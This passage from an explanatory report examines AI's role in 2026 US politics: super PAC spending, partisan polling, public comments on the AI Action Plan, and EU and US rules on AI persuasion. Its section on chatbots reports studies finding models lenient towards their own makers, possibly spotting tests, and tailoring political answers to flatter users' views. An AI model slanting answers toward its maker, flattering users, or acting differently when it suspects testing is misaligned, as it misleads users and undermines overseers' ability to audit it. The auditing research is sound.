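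The exit poll measured what voters thought of AI but not how much it affected their votes. A voter can think AI is harmful and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The ballot measures are better evidence that people cared about AI, because each concerned a single AI project or policy, but only some places had them.

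### Whether the money deterred legislators

A campaign against one legislator can influence others who are never targeted. *The Influence Machine*, a blog post, relays claims that Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of Bores and that people in Washington were advising members of Congress not to take positions in favour of AI safety. The evidence is secondhand and comes from unnamed AI policy contacts, who may have wanted to draw attention to the threat. The logic is still sound, because legislators can be deterred if they believe the adverts might work, and a super PAC can use the same unspent money to threaten many people at once.

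The threat is most credible in primaries, where campaign contact seemed to have more effect in earlier experiments. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed". The adverts are unlikely to account for a margin that large, but other candidates may overlook that and remember the spending.

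Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at a progressive advocacy group, thinks legislators will fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. The victories of Rutinel and Wiener support his view, since each had written a strict AI law. But AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out. The group could therefore stop a bill that most voters want by making 41 senators afraid to support it.

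Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing legislators who expected a difficult primary with those who didn't, and checking whether the first group became less willing to sponsor AI bills after the attacks on Bores began. They would also have to check for the opposite effect, because Public First's money could make legislators afraid to support preemption.

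## How a changed debate would affect the rules for AI

A society can fail to control a dangerous technology because people can't discuss the danger properly. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called this discourse impairment and counted it among the social conditions that could make human extinction from AI more likely. They described four forms:

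- Alarmism: people raise so many unreasonable alarms about AI that others stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.
- Politicisation: opinions on the risks come to follow political ideology, as opinions on climate change have in the United States.
- Secrecy: researchers decide that some information about AI risk is too dangerous to share, so they can't work on it together.
- Association with science fiction: the risks sound like the plot of a film, so people take them less seriously than they should.

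Critch and Krueger wrote that discussion could go wrong in numerous ways. They did not name persuasion tools as a cause, but persuasion could worsen some of the problems they listed. The "Jonathan Doomer" account, for example, faked alarmism that made people who warn about AI look dangerous.

There is little sign that alarmism or science fiction has made the public dismiss the risks of AI. In Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% of registered voters said in October 2026 that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future. The share was about the same in August 2025, but it should have fallen since then if people were tiring of the warnings. Science fiction may even have made the risk easier to imagine. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *Terminator* when he told the Associated Press about his worries, and said that people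 relate to it.

### Whether AI policy has become partisan

Politicisation is easier to test, because pollsters report results by party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Since 2023, however, concern had fallen by nine points among Republicans and risen by five among Democrats. At that rate, concern would have been about eight points higher among Democrats than Republicans a year later. Pew Research Center (2026) put concern at 52% for the whole public in June 2026, which is consistent with either continued agreement between the parties or a new gap.

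Republicans and Democrats have grown further apart on some other questions. They had similar views of AI companies in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), but Republicans have since become more favourable towards the companies and Democrats much less favourable. Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

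The size of the gap depends on the question asked. The table below includes the Reuters poll and three others from 2026: a national poll reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a poll of Georgia voters in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), and a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

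| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | Tech.co |
| Guarantee an off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 | Tech.co |
| Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters |
| More government regulation (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Los Angeles Times |
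| Limit the building of data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters |
| Oppose more data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% | 32 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

Republicans and Democrats agree about specific safeguards but disagree more about slowing the industry down. Some of the agreement may be shallow, since few people would object to an off switch if the question mentions no downside. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll that did mention one. In that poll, 63% of respondents thought AI might really destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Still, most Republicans want stricter regulation, so AI policy is only partly politicised.

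These polls give no evidence that AI persuasion is the cause. Party leaders are a more likely cause, because Trump has repeatedly argued that limits on AI would help China. People also tend to trust a government run by their own party. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that Democrats had previously been the less sceptical party.

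It is also unclear whether voters associate AI with one party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue in September 2026. But in the survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

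If AI policy became fully partisan, campaigns would probably find it harder to change minds, as they do late in a general election. Good evidence would also be less persuasive, and the rules might change with every new government.

### What legislators learn from the 2026 elections

Before the midterms, legislators had reason to fear that the AI industry would spend against them, but they may now have more reason to fear voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who see the results as a mandate to act against the technology companies. Senator Ed Markey joked that the companies would have to plant new forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said her party's message about beating China had not resonated where it needed to.

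Politicians may be reading too much into the results, because a national swing against Republicans explains many of them. But a mistaken belief about voters can still change how a legislator votes. Someone who once avoided discussing AI safety for fear of hostile adverts might now avoid defending a useful data centre, and in both cases the public would hear fewer honest arguments.

Public demand for regulation had produced little federal law by the midterms. Trump had announced voluntary safety principles with six AI developers, but Reuters reported that the principles specified no consequences for companies that ignored them. States have done more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a privacy group that opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) counted over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400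 in the first half of 2026. More than 80% of the bills failed, but over half the states now have some AI law. The evidence that officials act on public debate is therefore stronger for the states than for Congress.

### The comments on the AI Action Plan

The White House AI Action Plan offers an unusual chance to compare what the public told officials about AI with what officials then did. The White House received more than 10,000 comments by the 15 March 2025 deadline and published the plan in July. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 755 came from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals.

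Nearly all the individuals who commented were worried that AI companies infringe copyright when they train their models, but the plan does not mention copyright. It also leaves out a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, both of which many organisations had requested. It did adopt popular proposals for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. Its campaign against "woke AI" was a priority for only a few of the organisations that commented.

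Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the comments by sender. Large technology companies sent 16, and smaller ones and investors sent 249. Another 9,318 came from a group the researchers called civil society, which included individuals. Industry generally wanted light regulation, and many companies wanted preemption. Civil society put more weight on accountability and protection from harm. On regulation, the plan was closer to industry's comments than to civil society's.

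That doesn't prove that industry's comments were more influential. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before they asked for comments, so he and the industry may have agreed from the start. In the speech that launched the plan, he discussed copyright and said that enforcement should not go too far, so he seems to have heard the objection and rejected it. The comments also weren't a random sample of public opinion, since writers and artists had a strong reason to comment.

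There is no evidence that the White House discounted these comments because it suspected AI had written them. But officials who want to ignore a large consultation now have the excuse that AI may have written the comments, and it would take a long investigation to show otherwise.

Software can also discard people's opinions without anyone intending it. Carvão and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the comments and to remove any that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. It removed 485, or about one in 20, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" and another that called AI a "huckster scam". This made sense for researchers looking for policy proposals, but both comments make the writer's attitude clear. An agency that used the same filter to measure public opinion would have to read the removed comments to find out whether it had lost more supporters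 or more opponents. It might also want to use another company's model, because Google had submitted a comment itself.

### Distrust and haste

Distrust can make people ignore both sound warnings and sound reassurances. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence that companies will develop it responsibly.

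Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a regulator judges both safe and dangerous models correctly 90% of the time. A warning from the regulator should raise their estimate to 90%, and a reassurance should lower it to 10%. If they think the regulator is right only 55% of the time, a warning should raise their estimate only to 55% and a reassurance should lower it only to 45%, even if the regulator is in fact excellent. Someone who thinks the regulator works for the industry might believe its warnings and ignore its reassurances.

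Distrust hasn't stopped people from wanting rules. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse in Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies left to regulate themselves "regulate toward their own interest", and that she wanted the government or some other outsider to regulate them. A person can want regulation and still doubt that the present government will do it well. That doubt may matter more later, when a regulator asks people to accept a particular decision.

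Public anger can also push legislators to write rules too quickly. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a parody video that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promised to make such videos illegal, and in September he signed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge blocked most of one law within weeks and struck down both in August 2025, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, and the other because it violated the right to free speech. Haste was only part of the problem, since legislators had begun work on the bills before the video appeared.

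Much of the public anger in 2026 was about data centres. 56% of voters in the Reuters poll wanted to limit their construction, and candidates from both parties called for a pause. Such limits might slow the industry, but they would do little about how chatbots influence voters. They could also delay other rules if legislators felt they had already dealt with AI.

### Chatbots that discuss their own makers

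People trying to understand a proposed AI law may ask a chatbot made by a company the law would regulate. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are lenient towards the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5.

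Finke and Casper measured whether each company's models were more favourable about their own company than expected, given the company's stories and the models' usual tone. Without these adjustments, a model could seem biased just because its maker's scandals were minor or because it describes everything mildly. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the model is always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

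The bias was 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. On the five-point scale, xAI's result equals about 0.6 points and OpenAI's a little over 0.1. Few users would notice this in a single conversation. For example, the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether DeepSeek should be regulated more because of OpenAI's claim that it had improperly harvested OpenAI's data. The model answered that regulation should follow evidence, "not competitive panic". That view is defensible, and it looks like bias only when compared with many other answers.

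Finke and Casper don't know what caused the bias. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or introduced the bias accidentally by training them on documents written by its own staff. The models might also have developed it themselves. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users towards an agenda, and under Anthropic's, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. But Anthropic also tells Claude to be careful about causing the company legal or reputational harm, and Finke and Casper think this might have contributed to the bias.

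For all four companies with a clear bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. Either the models are improving, or newer ones are better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models mentioned a possible test when a story was too recent to be in their training data. The study also had relatively few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The study's design could not detect a bias that all AI companies' models share. If every model's answers were equally lenient towards all AI companies, no model would favour its maker over the others, and every company would score 0. Researchers could test for a shared bias by comparing chatbots' answers about AI companies with their answers about drug or oil companies accused of similar misconduct.

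A chatbot's answers can also depend on who is asking. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched each user's views, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but it did not adapt its position to theirs. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

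On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave much the same answer to every user. Grok was the exception on climate and accommodated sceptics the most. Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. The newer one had stopped adapting to liberals on abortion but still adapted to conservatives. An audit that reported only the average position would have missed this, because the average hardly changed.

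Timoneda's experiment did not include questions about AI policy, but the same method would work for them. If a chatbot told both supporters and opponents of preemption that they were right, it could push the parties apart on AI without any campaign.

### Laws on AI persuasion in the European Union

The European Union has the broadest rules, though none bans persuasive AI as such. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Every political advert must show who paid for it and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular groups. Sponsors may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnic origin. The regulation covers adverts designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so it applies to campaigns about AI laws.

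Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, so small and rich campaigns alike lost a way to reach voters. The regulation is also poorly suited to chatbots. A chatbot that a campaign pays for might count as advertising, but an assistant's ordinary answer to a voter's question probably doesn't.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that changes minds with a long list of true claims would almost certainly be legal. Inventing evidence might break the ban, but a regulator would have to show that the deception distorted people's decisions and was likely to cause them or others significant harm.

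The Act's disclosure rules, originally scheduled for August 2026, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. Publishers must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A site like Acutus, where the reviewer's objections typically disappeared within a minute, would force regulators to decide how much review is enough.

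AI systems designed to influence votes face stricter duties, including risk assessment and human oversight. Software that only helps a campaign with its internal organisation is exempt. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

### US law and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The United States has no comparable federal law. State deepfake laws mostly deal with fake images, audio or video of candidates near an election. They normally don't cover a campaign chatbot that argues in text, or an advert that discusses a bill but shows no candidate. Some states also require companies to disclose AI-generated content or the use of AI in decisions about consumers, but federal officials are now challenging state AI laws.

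In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. A December 2025 executive order had directed its chairman to issue one. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it trains a chatbot to put some other aim, such as "equity", ahead of accuracy without clearly telling them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that the policy would threaten companies with punishment for obeying state AI laws. In its view, only Congress can override those laws, and Congress has repeatedly declined to do so.

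Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object mainly on free-speech grounds. They argue that developers have no neutral version of a chatbot to return to, because every developer has to choose what its model learns and how it answers. If the FTC decided which of those choices were accurate, it would be judging opinions. They compare this to a government agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial policy or print a permanent disclaimer. A future administration could use the same power against chatbots' answers on climate change or vaccines.

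This objection is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to be accurate. The conspiracy experiments suggest that an accuracy rule could reduce real harm, but a government with the power to enforce the rule could also influence what chatbots tell voters about the government. The feedback loop would then include the regulator. Officials would change the chatbots, the chatbots would change public opinion, and the public would elect the officials.

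US courts may not allow such a rule anyway. In 2024, the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. It did not settle whether this covers every recommendation algorithm, let alone chatbots. Brown (2026) points out in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that users may also have a right to receive information. That right could make some limits on chatbots illegitimate even if neither the software nor its maker has a right to speak.

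A law limiting how many claims a campaign's chatbot could make would restrict both the campaign's speech and what voters could learn from it. Requiring the chatbot to name its sponsor would probably be easier to defend. Public Knowledge and its allies also think transparency rules are more likely to survive in court than the FTC's proposal. However, they object to the proposal's disclaimers because these would force companies to repeat the government's view of what is accurate.
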